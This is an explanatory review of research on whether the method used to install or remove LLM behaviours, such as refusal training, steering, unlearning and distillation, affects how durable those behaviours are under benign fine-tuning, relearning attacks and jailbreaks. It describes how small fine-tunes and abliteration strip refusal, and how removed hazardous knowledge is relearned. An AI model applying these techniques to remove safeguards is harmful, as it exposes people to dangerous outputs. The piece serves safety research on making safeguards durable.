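# Does the method that installed or removed a behaviour affect how durable it is?

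## What durability means and how it is tested

In research on large language models, durability is the degree to which the installation or removal of a behaviour withstands further training or an attack. Researchers most often test refusal, such as a chatbot declining to help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers install refusal late in training, after the model has learned language and much general knowledge, and they can choose among several methods. Other methods remove behaviours or knowledge. Whether the choice of method affects durability matters in practice because many developers publish their models for anyone to modify, and some who keep theirs private still let customers train them further.

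Testing a model's present behaviour cannot show how durable that behaviour is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model from Meta, extra training in refusal, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Neither copy then gave a harmful answer to any request in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. They then briefly trained each copy on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions with helpful answers. Afterwards both copies complied with most of the harmful requests, but the copy with 256 refusal examples complied with 85.7% and the copy with about 10,000 complied with 59.6%, a gap of 26 points between models that had scored the same before this training.

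Guo and colleagues used the same safety training recipe for both copies and varied only the data, so the gap between them can't be used to compare methods. Much of the literature on durability also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method, though less obviously, because studies rarely change the method without changing something else.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. Many experiments in this field use models with seven or eight billion weights. Text enters the model as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes through a few dozen layers, each of which computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations differ for every request, while the weights stay the same. Some methods for changing behaviour alter the activations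 and leave the weights alone.

During training, a program compares the model's predictions with targets, computes a measure of error called the loss, and shifts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. Each shift is called an update, or gradient step. The learning rate sets the size of the update, the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a model that has already had its main training, usually with far less data.

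Even "the same fine-tune" needs a precise description, because the result can depend on how the weights are updated. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. When Guo and colleagues repeated their 100-example round with LoRA, the less protected copy of Llama ended at 24.5% instead of 85.7%.

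### What each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For a request *x* and an example response *y*, it minimizes −log p(*y*|*x*), which raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. This objective does not mark any response as bad.

Preference optimization adds that contrast by training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, write the quantity that DPO maximizes in a form equivalent to log σ(βG⁺ − γG⁻). G⁺ and G⁻ are the gains in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses since training began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ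 set the strength of each term.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text. It produces several responses to a request, a scoring program or another model gives each a reward, and the update favours responses that scored above the group's average. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) describes a version that weights each response in proportion to (r − r̄)/s, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

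Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. It replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour and *α* is the steering strength. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses this formula for refusal, where a positive *α* moves the model towards refusing and a negative *α* towards complying. The direction *v* is typically the average activation on prompts that bring out the behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not.

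Embedded steering writes the change into the weights, so it stays with the model and adds no computation at run time. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) explains that its form of embedding can remove or rescale whatever the model already computes along a direction, but cannot add a fixed amount along it. Abliteration is a form of embedded steering that removes the direction through which a model refuses requests. It needs no training on example responses.

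Merging combines models by averaging, adding or subtracting their weights, without new training examples. A developer might average a model that is good at refusing harmful requests with one that is good at mathematics, hoping to keep both abilities. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, point out that keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning amounts to merging at every step, because it repeatedly mixes earlier weights back in.

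Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge or capability. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. One simple method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Another scrambles the model's activations on the forget examples.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually copies the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone. The student's weights may start random or come from an existing model, and that choice matters a good deal for durability.

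The methods may differ less in their effects than these descriptions suggest. Jain and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and unlearning in an artificial language they designed, with supporting experiments on Llama models. They found that all three methods made small weight changes that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and grouped them into a separate cluster from the safe ones.

### The three tests

A test of relearning speed measures how quickly a removed capability returns. The tester fine-tunes the model on examples of what it was meant to lose and plots the recovery against the number of updates. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran this attack for 500 steps at several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, because they reasoned that a real attacker would choose the best setting. They compared the unlearned model with an oracle model, which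 is trained from the start without the data that unlearning tries to remove. Fine-tuning eventually teaches the oracle the missing material too, but if the unlearned model learns it much sooner, some of the capability was still in its weights.

The same procedure works for refusal. A tester fine-tunes the model on harmful examples and counts the updates until refusal disappears.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, so it tests the model without changing its weights. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests the model complies with under a given attack. Researchers also use ASR when the attack is fine-tuning, as with the 85.7% and 59.6% above.

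Attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as compliance. Kim and colleagues used a keyword rule, which called a response safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. They also had GPT-4 grade responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as unsafe. A rambling, useless answer with no refusal phrase would count as unsafe under the keyword rule but could easily count as safe under GPT-4 grading, so ASR figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

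The remaining test is whether the behaviour survives benign fine-tuning, which is ordinary later training not aimed at that behaviour, such as a company adapting a model to its customer records. The tester measures the behaviour, runs the training, and measures again.

A safeguard that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another, partly because the tests concern different people. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguish an average case, in which a well-meaning user removes a safeguard by accident, from a worst case, in which an adversary tries everything available. Benign fine-tuning tests the average case, while relearning attacks and jailbreaks test the worst case, where one success is enough. They call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it or can do so only with much greater difficulty.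 This is a demanding standard because anyone with the weights can change them in any way.

Researchers first reported in 2023 that small fine-tunes undo safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even popular datasets of harmless instructions weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and of Llama-2-7b-Chat. Openly harmful examples weaken safeguards faster. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured an attack success rate of 1.5% before fine-tuning on such examples, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They attributed the fragility to safety training that mostly alters the first few tokens of a response. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two newer models on two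 harmless datasets, five times each, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) both take the effect as established and study which training examples produce it.

### Repair is a separate property

Repairability is how easily a lost behaviour can be deliberately restored. It needs to be measured separately from how easily the behaviour breaks, because a behaviour that breaks easily may also be easy to restore. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and fifty were enough after a fine-tune on 5,000 examples.

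Some of the loss could be reversed without training. When the researchers forced each response to begin with a short refusal phrase, ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.85% in the copy with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the copy with 10,000. Adding a fixed phrase doesn't teach the model anything about harm, so this looks like good evidence that the fine-tune left much of the refusal mechanism intact but disrupted its link to the output. A behaviour with low durability may therefore still be present in the weights after fine-tuning suppresses it. Kabir and Tiganj likewise list repairability among the properties that a harmfulness score does not measure.

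### Why the starting behaviour has to match

Suppose a developer trains two models to refuse harmful requests, using a different method for each, and then gives both the same benign fine-tuning. In this invented example, the attack success rate rises from 2% to 40% for model A and from 30% to 55% for model B. Which model's safety training was more durable?

A's rate rose from 2% to 40%, and B's rose from 30% to 55%. A did better if durability is judged by the final rate, but B did better if it is judged by the increase, which was 25 points for B and 38 for A. B's advantage is larger when the increases are compared as ratios, since A's rate grew twentyfold and B's less than doubled.

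A third way to score the models brings in an untreated one, the same starting model without the safety training. Say its ASR is 60%. A then began with an advantage of 58 points and B with an advantage of 30, and one can ask what share of that advantage each model kept. Much depends on the untreated model's own ASR after the benign fine-tune:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise | Advantage kept if the untreated model stays at 60% | Advantage kept if the untreated model rises to 80% |
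|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 38 points | 20 of 58 points (34%) | 40 of 58 points (69%) |
| B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 5 of 30 points (17%) | 25 of 30 points (83%) |

A kept twice the share that B did if the fine-tune leaves the untreated model unchanged, but B kept the larger share if the fine-tune raises the untreated model to 80%. The shares are equal when the untreated model rises to about 71%. Measures of this kind, such as the preservation score of Glass and colleagues, also become unstable when the original advantage is small. If a model began only two points better than the untreated one, a two-point measurement error can change the result from keeping the whole advantage to keeping none of it.

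In one real comparison, which method looked more durable depended on the measure and the jailbreak used. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three models with DPO and separately steered the same three, using the same amount of data, then tested them with jailbreaks before and after benign fine-tuning. Under one jailbreak, the average attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 43.6% for the DPO models, from 30.8% to 60.2% with the strongest of the steering methods, and from 41.1% to 73.5% for the untreated models. The DPO models had the largest rise but still the lowest final rate. DPO kept 78% of its advantage over the untreated models, while steering kept 129% because the untreated models deteriorated more than the steered ones. Under a second jailbreak, DPO kept 90% of its advantage and steering kept 40%.

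This problem goes away if the models have matched behaviour, meaning that they score about the same on the behaviour before any durability test begins. With equal starting points, the model with the higher final ASR also has the larger rise and keeps a smaller share of the advantage, so all three measures rank the models in the same order. This seems the strongest reason to insist on matching.

Matching models by ASR is less reliable at the extremes of the scale. If two models both score 0%, one may still be much closer than the other to starting to comply, and ASR cannot measure that difference. A continuous measure can help. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) compares its models by loss on held-out text, which separates models that look alike on coarser scores. It too found that training recipes with nearly equal results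 at first could retain a capability very differently after later fine-tuning.

### What still differs between matched models

Comparing two methods at equal ASR is not enough to make the comparison fair, because the two models can still differ in several other ways, any of which may explain why the behaviour lasts longer in one of them. Some of these differences arise when the developer installs the behaviour, and others arise in the durability test.

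Learning rate and number of updates are the most familiar confounders. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless dataset and reduced the resulting attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% by changing the learning rate, batch size and related settings, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness stayed about the same. They argue that poor settings cause much of the damage reported in the literature, more than any inherent conflict between usefulness and safety. This may not hold in general, because Guo and colleagues found that gentler forms of fine-tuning protected refusal well at 100 examples but much less well at 5,000. Still, if two methods are compared at different learning rates, any difference in durability could be due to the learning rates.

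The stopping rule causes a subtler problem, because training until behaviour matches can leave other variables unmatched. Kabir and Tiganj removed refusal from the same models by SFT and by RL, aiming for equal final compliance. RL reached high compliance quickly. Stopping SFT early left compliance noticeably lower, while continuing until it caught up cost the model more of its general ability. They chose to match compliance, so the learning rate and number of updates differed between methods. They acknowledge that some of the extra damage under SFT may come from the optimization and not from the learning objective.

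Feng and colleagues handled the stopping point for training differently. In one experiment they trained every model until its loss on held-out text stopped improving, so that unequal training time could not account for the result. In another they fixed the total amount of data and varied only when the model saw it. They also tracked how well each model learned the later task. A model that learns little from the later fine-tune will tend to forget little as well, so it would look durable on a graph of retention alone.

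The amount of data caused, or at least contributed to, the gap in the opening example. The kind of data can matter just as much. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, two harmless instruction datasets left the attack success rate at 16% and 18%, while a third, ORCA, left it at 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), however, found that a small selection from a harmless dataset can do far more harm than its contents suggest.

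As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their fine-tuning data, replaced the human answers with the model's own, and trained again. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on human answers. RL trains on the model's own responses and SFT usually does not, so part of the apparent difference between the two methods could come from whose text the model trains on. The source of the text can fairly be counted as part of the method, but RL should then be compared with SFT on the model's own responses, and few studies include that comparison.

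Training data can also weaken a particular behaviour. Glass and colleagues trained steered models with SFT and with RL and found very different losses of the steered behaviour. However, about one in a thousand of their SFT examples contained a refusal for the model to copy, while RL gave a much sparser signal towards refusal. The datasets and settings also differed, and they warn against treating the contrast as a comparison of methods.

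A model's starting weights affect durability even when the training is identical. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on the same 256 safety examples, and both reached an attack success rate of 0%. After the same 100-example LoRA fine-tune, the rate was 24.5% for Llama and 0.1% for Qwen. A study that applied one method to Llama and another to Qwen would have shown a large difference between the methods even if they were equally durable.

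Chance also affects test results. The random seed fixes, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training examples. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, models with the same data and settings scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, depending on the seed. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defences that their inventors had presented as resistant to fine-tuning attacks, one of which had originally been evaluated without shuffling the attack data. When they shuffled the data and used several seeds, both defences failed in some runs under almost the original conditions. Running many seeds takes a lot of computing power, and few studies do it. Guo and colleagues averaged over two seeds, and Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat their runs across seeds because their computing power was limited. Seed variation alone probably doesn't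 explain gaps of 26 points, but a five-point gap between two methods, with one run of each, is weak evidence that the methods differ.

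## Same outputs, different starting weights: the distillation experiment

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of those confounders. They trained two models with the same teacher, text and settings, varying only the starting weights. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something can still have the capability in its weights.

### The design

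Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. In the main setting, the models had about 100 million weights, and the goal was to remove Korean while keeping English. A base model was trained on about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle model was trained on about one billion tokens of English only. In a second setting, the models had about 300 million weights. The base model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

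They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token predictions on the same mixture of English and Korean text. The pretrained student began as a copy of the base model, so it could already predict Korean text. The fresh student began with random weights. On the Korean passages, both were trained to match a model that had never been trained on Korean.

The measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a given point in a text, let p(v) be the probability that the oracle gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) the probability that the student gives to it. The divergence is

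KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If the oracle puts 90% on one token and 10% on another, for example, and the student splits its probability evenly between them, the divergence is about 0.37. Averaging over many positions gives a single number for how differently two models behave on a body of text. For both students that number ended up close to zero. This is a much tighter match than equal attack success rates, because it compares the models' full predictions and not only whether they comply.

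Next the researchers ran their 500-step relearning attack on both students and the oracle, at ten learning rates from one millionth to one thousandth. Each run used about eight million tokens of Korean text, less than 1% of the base model's original training data.

The pretrained student recovered its Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models followed the same pattern. Even the arithmetic oracle, which had never seen a multiplication problem, reached about 50% under this attack.

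Both students were distilled from the same teacher on the same data, so the method doesn't explain why one was far less durable than the other. The students differed in whether their weights held the capability before distillation began.

### Why matching outputs leaves the capability in the weights

A made-up network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its output is *a* × *b* × the input, where *b* represents a learned skill and *a* represents the connection between the skill and the output. After training, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 5, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1.

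Training this network to output 0 with the loss ½(*ab*)² gives a slope of *ab*² = 5 for *a* and *a*²*b* = 0.2 for *b*, so the first update moves *a* 25 times as far as *b*. If the steps are small, training ends with *a* at 0 and *b* at about 4.996. This disconnects the skill from the output but leaves it otherwise almost unchanged. The output is then 0 for every input and the loss is zero, so further training of this kind will never reduce *b*.

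A fresh network with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1 also outputs 0 for every input, so no test of outputs could distinguish it from the old network. But if both train towards an output of 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, the first update raises the old network's output to about 0.25 and the fresh network's to 0.0001.

Real networks are much more complicated, but they share the two features that matter here. Training moves a weight further if the output is more sensitive to it, and stops once the outputs match. The pretrained student could match the oracle by disconnecting its knowledge of Korean, and relearning could then reconnect it. The evidence for this in the actual models is indirect, because Lee and colleagues inferred the leftover structure from the speed of relearning and did not locate it in the weights.

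A theoretical result points the same way. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning can make a model behave like one retrained without the forget set. They considered linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down, and two models that learn the same two datasets in opposite orders. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. If the models' weights differ by Δ₀ at the start, then after *t* steps they differ by

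Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Here X contains the *k* forget examples and η is the step size. No step can shrink the difference, and it grows exponentially in the directions spanned by the forget examples. The two models' predictions therefore move apart, and eventually at most one model can be close to the retrained model.

Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to all of them. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders. This comparison is looser than the one with the two students because the copies could already differ in behaviour before unlearning, and the proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. The result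 still supports the general point that a model's training history leaves traces in its weights that affect what later training does.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already had an oracle would release it, so the practical version of the experiment replaces the oracle with a model that is easier to produce. This model has been through ordinary unlearning and no longer shows the capability, even if it would relearn it quickly. A fresh student then learns to copy that model's outputs. If the teacher shows no Korean, the student has none to copy, whatever remains in the teacher's weights.

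Lee and colleagues tried this with three ways of producing the teacher: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set; MaxEnt, which flattens the model's predictions on that set; and RMU, which scrambles the model's activations. MaxEnt worked well on the language models. The loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would score by spreading its guesses evenly over the vocabulary, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell by eight points.

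The student learned from the original training text, Korean included, with as many updates as the model had received in its first training. It resisted relearning better than its teacher in every case, and in some cases it came close to a model trained on data from which the researchers had removed all the Korean or all the multiplication and division.

The weakest case was RMU in arithmetic, where the students relearned quickly. RMU did not separate the operations well. One setting that reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 2.5% also halved accuracy on addition and subtraction, while gentler settings left more of the unwanted skill in the teacher's outputs, which the student learns to copy.

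### UNDO and the price of robustness

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model did, at least in these experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It takes the suppressed model, meaning the one that has been through ordinary unlearning, damages a copy of it, and repairs the copy by distillation. The damage follows a simple formula:

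perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise.

The noise consists of random numbers like those a new network starts with, and β sets its size. The important setting is α, the fraction of the old model that is lost, which runs from 0 (an undamaged copy) to 1 (nothing of the old model left). At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount.

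The suppressed model is then the teacher for its damaged copy. Distillation continues until the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has trained on the full dataset once. The teacher's outputs show English ability but no Korean ability, so distillation should restore only the copy's English.

A higher α destroys more of the hidden capability, but also more of everything else, so the repair takes longer. The researchers scored robustness from 0, for a model as easy to retrain as one with unlearning alone, to 1, for a model as resistant as one trained on filtered data. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean, while the arithmetic models needed about 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The size of the noise mattered much less than α, which suggests that the robustness comes from losing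 the old weights, not from what replaces them.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. With about 30% of the compute, it achieved about half the robustness. UNDO reduces labelling far more. Perfect filtering requires labelling the entire training corpus as text to keep or discard, whereas Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of it, enough to run the initial unlearning. For a developer with trillions of tokens of training text, that could matter more than the reduction in compute.

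### Results on hazardous knowledge

Korean and long division were convenient stand-ins for knowledge that someone would need to remove. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge, here in biology and cybersecurity. The model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that was already fully trained. They applied MaxEnt or RMU, then UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 before the repair.

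They attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of relearning, each at several learning rates, and reported the most successful attack against each method. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant in both subjects. It also reduced general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods that reduced general ability by a similar amount were about as robust, so UNDO mostly lost the clear lead it had in the synthetic settings.

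The likely reason is that the repair was far too short. The researchers could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google had used to train the model. The table gives the model's MMLU score after repair at different levels of damage. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses would score 25%.

| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
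| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

In the synthetic settings, by comparison, repair at α = 0.6 took around 35% of the training corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues expect that a large developer, with the original corpus and much more computing power, would not have this problem. That seems plausible, but it is an extrapolation from models at most a twentieth of the size, or close to a tenth in the arithmetic setting. The experiment on hazardous knowledge used less than half the α at which the arithmetic models began to benefit, so it gives little evidence either way about what strong damage and a full repair would do.

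### Could something else explain the difference?

Unlearn-then-distil involves much more training than ordinary unlearning, as well as fresh weights. Ordinary unlearning with MaxEnt took 100 updates for language and 10 for arithmetic, and distillation then added a complete training run. Perhaps that much extra training would make any model harder to retrain, whatever weights it started from. The oracle-matching experiment is a good control for this, because the pretrained student went through the same full distillation on the right outputs as the fresh student and still relearned fast.

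UNDO has a similar confounder that is harder to dismiss. Models with a higher α take longer to recover and so receive more distillation, which means the rise in robustness with α combines the effects of damage and repair. The pretrained student suggests that repair alone does little, but a cleaner test would hold the amount of distillation fixed while varying α.

The students' outputs also matched only approximately. The KL divergence between them was near zero, but that figure is an average over ordinary text and can hide small differences. This probably doesn't threaten the main conclusion, because differences that small seem unlikely to produce such a large gap in relearning speed without some leftover structure behind them. Still, the researchers showed a close match only on the text they used for the comparison, and the students may respond differently to some unusual prompts.

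A more serious worry is that the synthetic splits were unusually clean. English and Korean have different scripts and rarely appear in the same sentence, so a teacher can suppress Korean almost completely and leave English intact. But hazardous biology shares vocabulary, facts and reasoning with ordinary biology. The team ran into this kind of overlap when they used a collection of simple children's stories to try to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. A student distilled from the unlearned model was vulnerable to relearning, although the team says a model trained on filtered data would not have been.

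A critic of the paper argued that RMU, at least, roughly detects harmful text and produces noise in response, so distilling from an RMU model should be much the same as filtering out the harmful text and distilling from the original model. The team replied that an unmodified teacher's predictions transmit unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A sentence about the public location is harmless, but when the teacher predicts the city's name, it also gives some probability to the secret one, and the student copies both. In a preliminary experiment on the same children's stories, a student learned the unwanted material this way even though the team had filtered it out of the distillation text. Filtering worked better for Korean, presumably because English sentences rarely lead a model to predict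 Korean words.

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studied this kind of leak in a model simple enough to analyse. A teacher memorized a set of examples, and a student trained on the teacher's full output probabilities for only some of them. Given enough of these examples, the student scored 55% or more on the memorized examples it had never seen. This happens because a linear model's outputs are simple functions of its weights, so enough exact outputs determine the weights, and with them everything the teacher memorized. A large language model is much harder to reconstruct, but the result is a reason not to assume that a student learns only what the distillation text is about.

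Distillation from an unlearned teacher therefore seems to protect against capabilities that the teacher never expresses, even indirectly. It is easy to keep a teacher from expressing Korean, but it may be hard to prevent, or even detect, the expression of dangerous knowledge that is closely tied to useful knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested only resistance to relearning, so their results don't show how their students would fare against other ways of drawing out a capability.

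### Does robust removal require damage?

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, has since drawn a stronger conclusion from these results. He argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction and support many behaviours at once, rather than storing its capabilities in separate compartments. In his view, removing one capability properly means rebuilding much of the structure it shares with others, and low-compute unlearning needs little compute because it leaves that structure alone. Robust removal would then require sufficient damage to the model, though such damage wouldn't guarantee it, and the search for a robust algorithm that needs little compute may be misguided. Lee offers this as a personal view and acknowledges that he has no formal argument for one of its main assumptions, that reconnecting intact structure will always be easier in later training than building something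 new.

The critic who compared RMU to filtering was less pessimistic about the same results. He had expected much more from UNDO and thought 30% of full training was a lot of compute for half the robustness, but he blamed this on damaging every weight equally. He guessed that more targeted damage could achieve nearly perfect robustness with about 1% of the original compute. The authors agreed that targeted damage was promising. They were also surprised that distillation had taken as much compute as training from scratch, when the critic expected something closer to a tenth. This was possibly because they had trained the original models only briefly, which would make distillation's share of compute look large. If so, a developer could need considerably less compute for UNDO, relative to full training, than their figures suggest.

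Some later work supports the idea that precise changes can make unlearning robust without heavy damage to the model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and stopped as soon as the model's performance on general text had worsened by 0.1%. By its measure, the unlearning was 30 times as robust as with competing methods, which were allowed to worsen general performance by up to 3%. Allowing CIR to do ten times as much damage brought almost no further benefit. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a further stage to RMU on a smaller Llama model. This also reduced recovery after both harmful and benign fine-tuning, but slightly lowered retained knowledge and general ability.

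These results don't fit easily with a simple rule that more damage means more robustness. They fit better with Lee's actual claim, because performance on general text is a poor measure of how much of a model's structure has changed. A method could badly damage the part of the network that matters for cybersecurity and barely affect the rest. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that which weights move matters more than how far they move, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that an attacker can most easily undo changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most. If that is right, damage is still necessary, but much less of it may be enough if it is in the right place.

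Newer evidence also supports the pessimistic side. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. Some slowed it, but only at the smaller rates. This is a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on a single learning rate. However, prevention is too strict a standard for deciding whether a capability is gone, since an oracle, a model trained without the unwanted data, would fail it too. Researchers can compare relearning speed with an oracle's when the models have 100 million weights, because training a second model of that size is feasible. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, it would mean repeating most of Meta's training. Without that comparison, a 30-fold improvement over weak competitors could still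 leave the model well short of an oracle.

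## Unlearning methods compared by how fast the knowledge returns

Few developers can afford to train an oracle model, so most relearning studies compare unlearning methods with one another, and they disagree about which is best. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), two of the most widely used methods, have each beaten the other in different studies. The results seem to differ largely because some teams attacked harder than others, and some let unlearning do more damage to the rest of the model.

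### What each method pushes on

Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is often the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Below, p is the probability the model gives a text in the forget set.

Gradient ascent uses

forget loss = log p,

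which is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. In its plain form it has no retain loss, and gradient difference adds one. The weakness of both is that log p has no floor. It keeps falling as p approaches zero, so the push never fades, and a long run can wreck the model.

MaxEnt gives training a target that it can reach. For a vocabulary of V tokens, one way to write its loss at each position is

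forget loss = −(1/V) Σ log p(v),

summed over every token v. This is smallest when all tokens are equally likely, and at that point the push stops.

NPO adapts DPO by treating the forget set as rejected responses and leaving out the preferred ones. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, then

forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is p/p₀. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.77 when the text is a hundred times less likely than before, and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. A ten-billion-fold drop is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

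RMU ignores the outputs and works on the activations h at one layer:

forget loss = ‖h − cu‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. Its retain loss keeps the activations on retain examples close to their original values.

Methods that work on outputs can leave the knowledge in the weights, because any weight change that produces the desired outputs is enough, even one that only disconnects the knowledge, as in the two-weight network described earlier. RMU only has to disrupt the activations at one layer, so the later layers can keep their ability to process normal activations. In its common form, RMU edits three layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

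### Relearning from 20 to 60 examples

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with seven billion weights. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimization, a modified training method that was the study's main subject.

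| Method | MMLU after unlearning | WMDP before attack | After 20 examples | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

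Without SAM, NPO looks clearly the most durable after 20 examples, but its lead is almost gone after 40. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the original Zephyr at 64% on WMDP biology, so after 40 examples nearly all the removed knowledge had returned under all three methods. The attacker needed about 20 more examples to undo NPO than to undo RMU.

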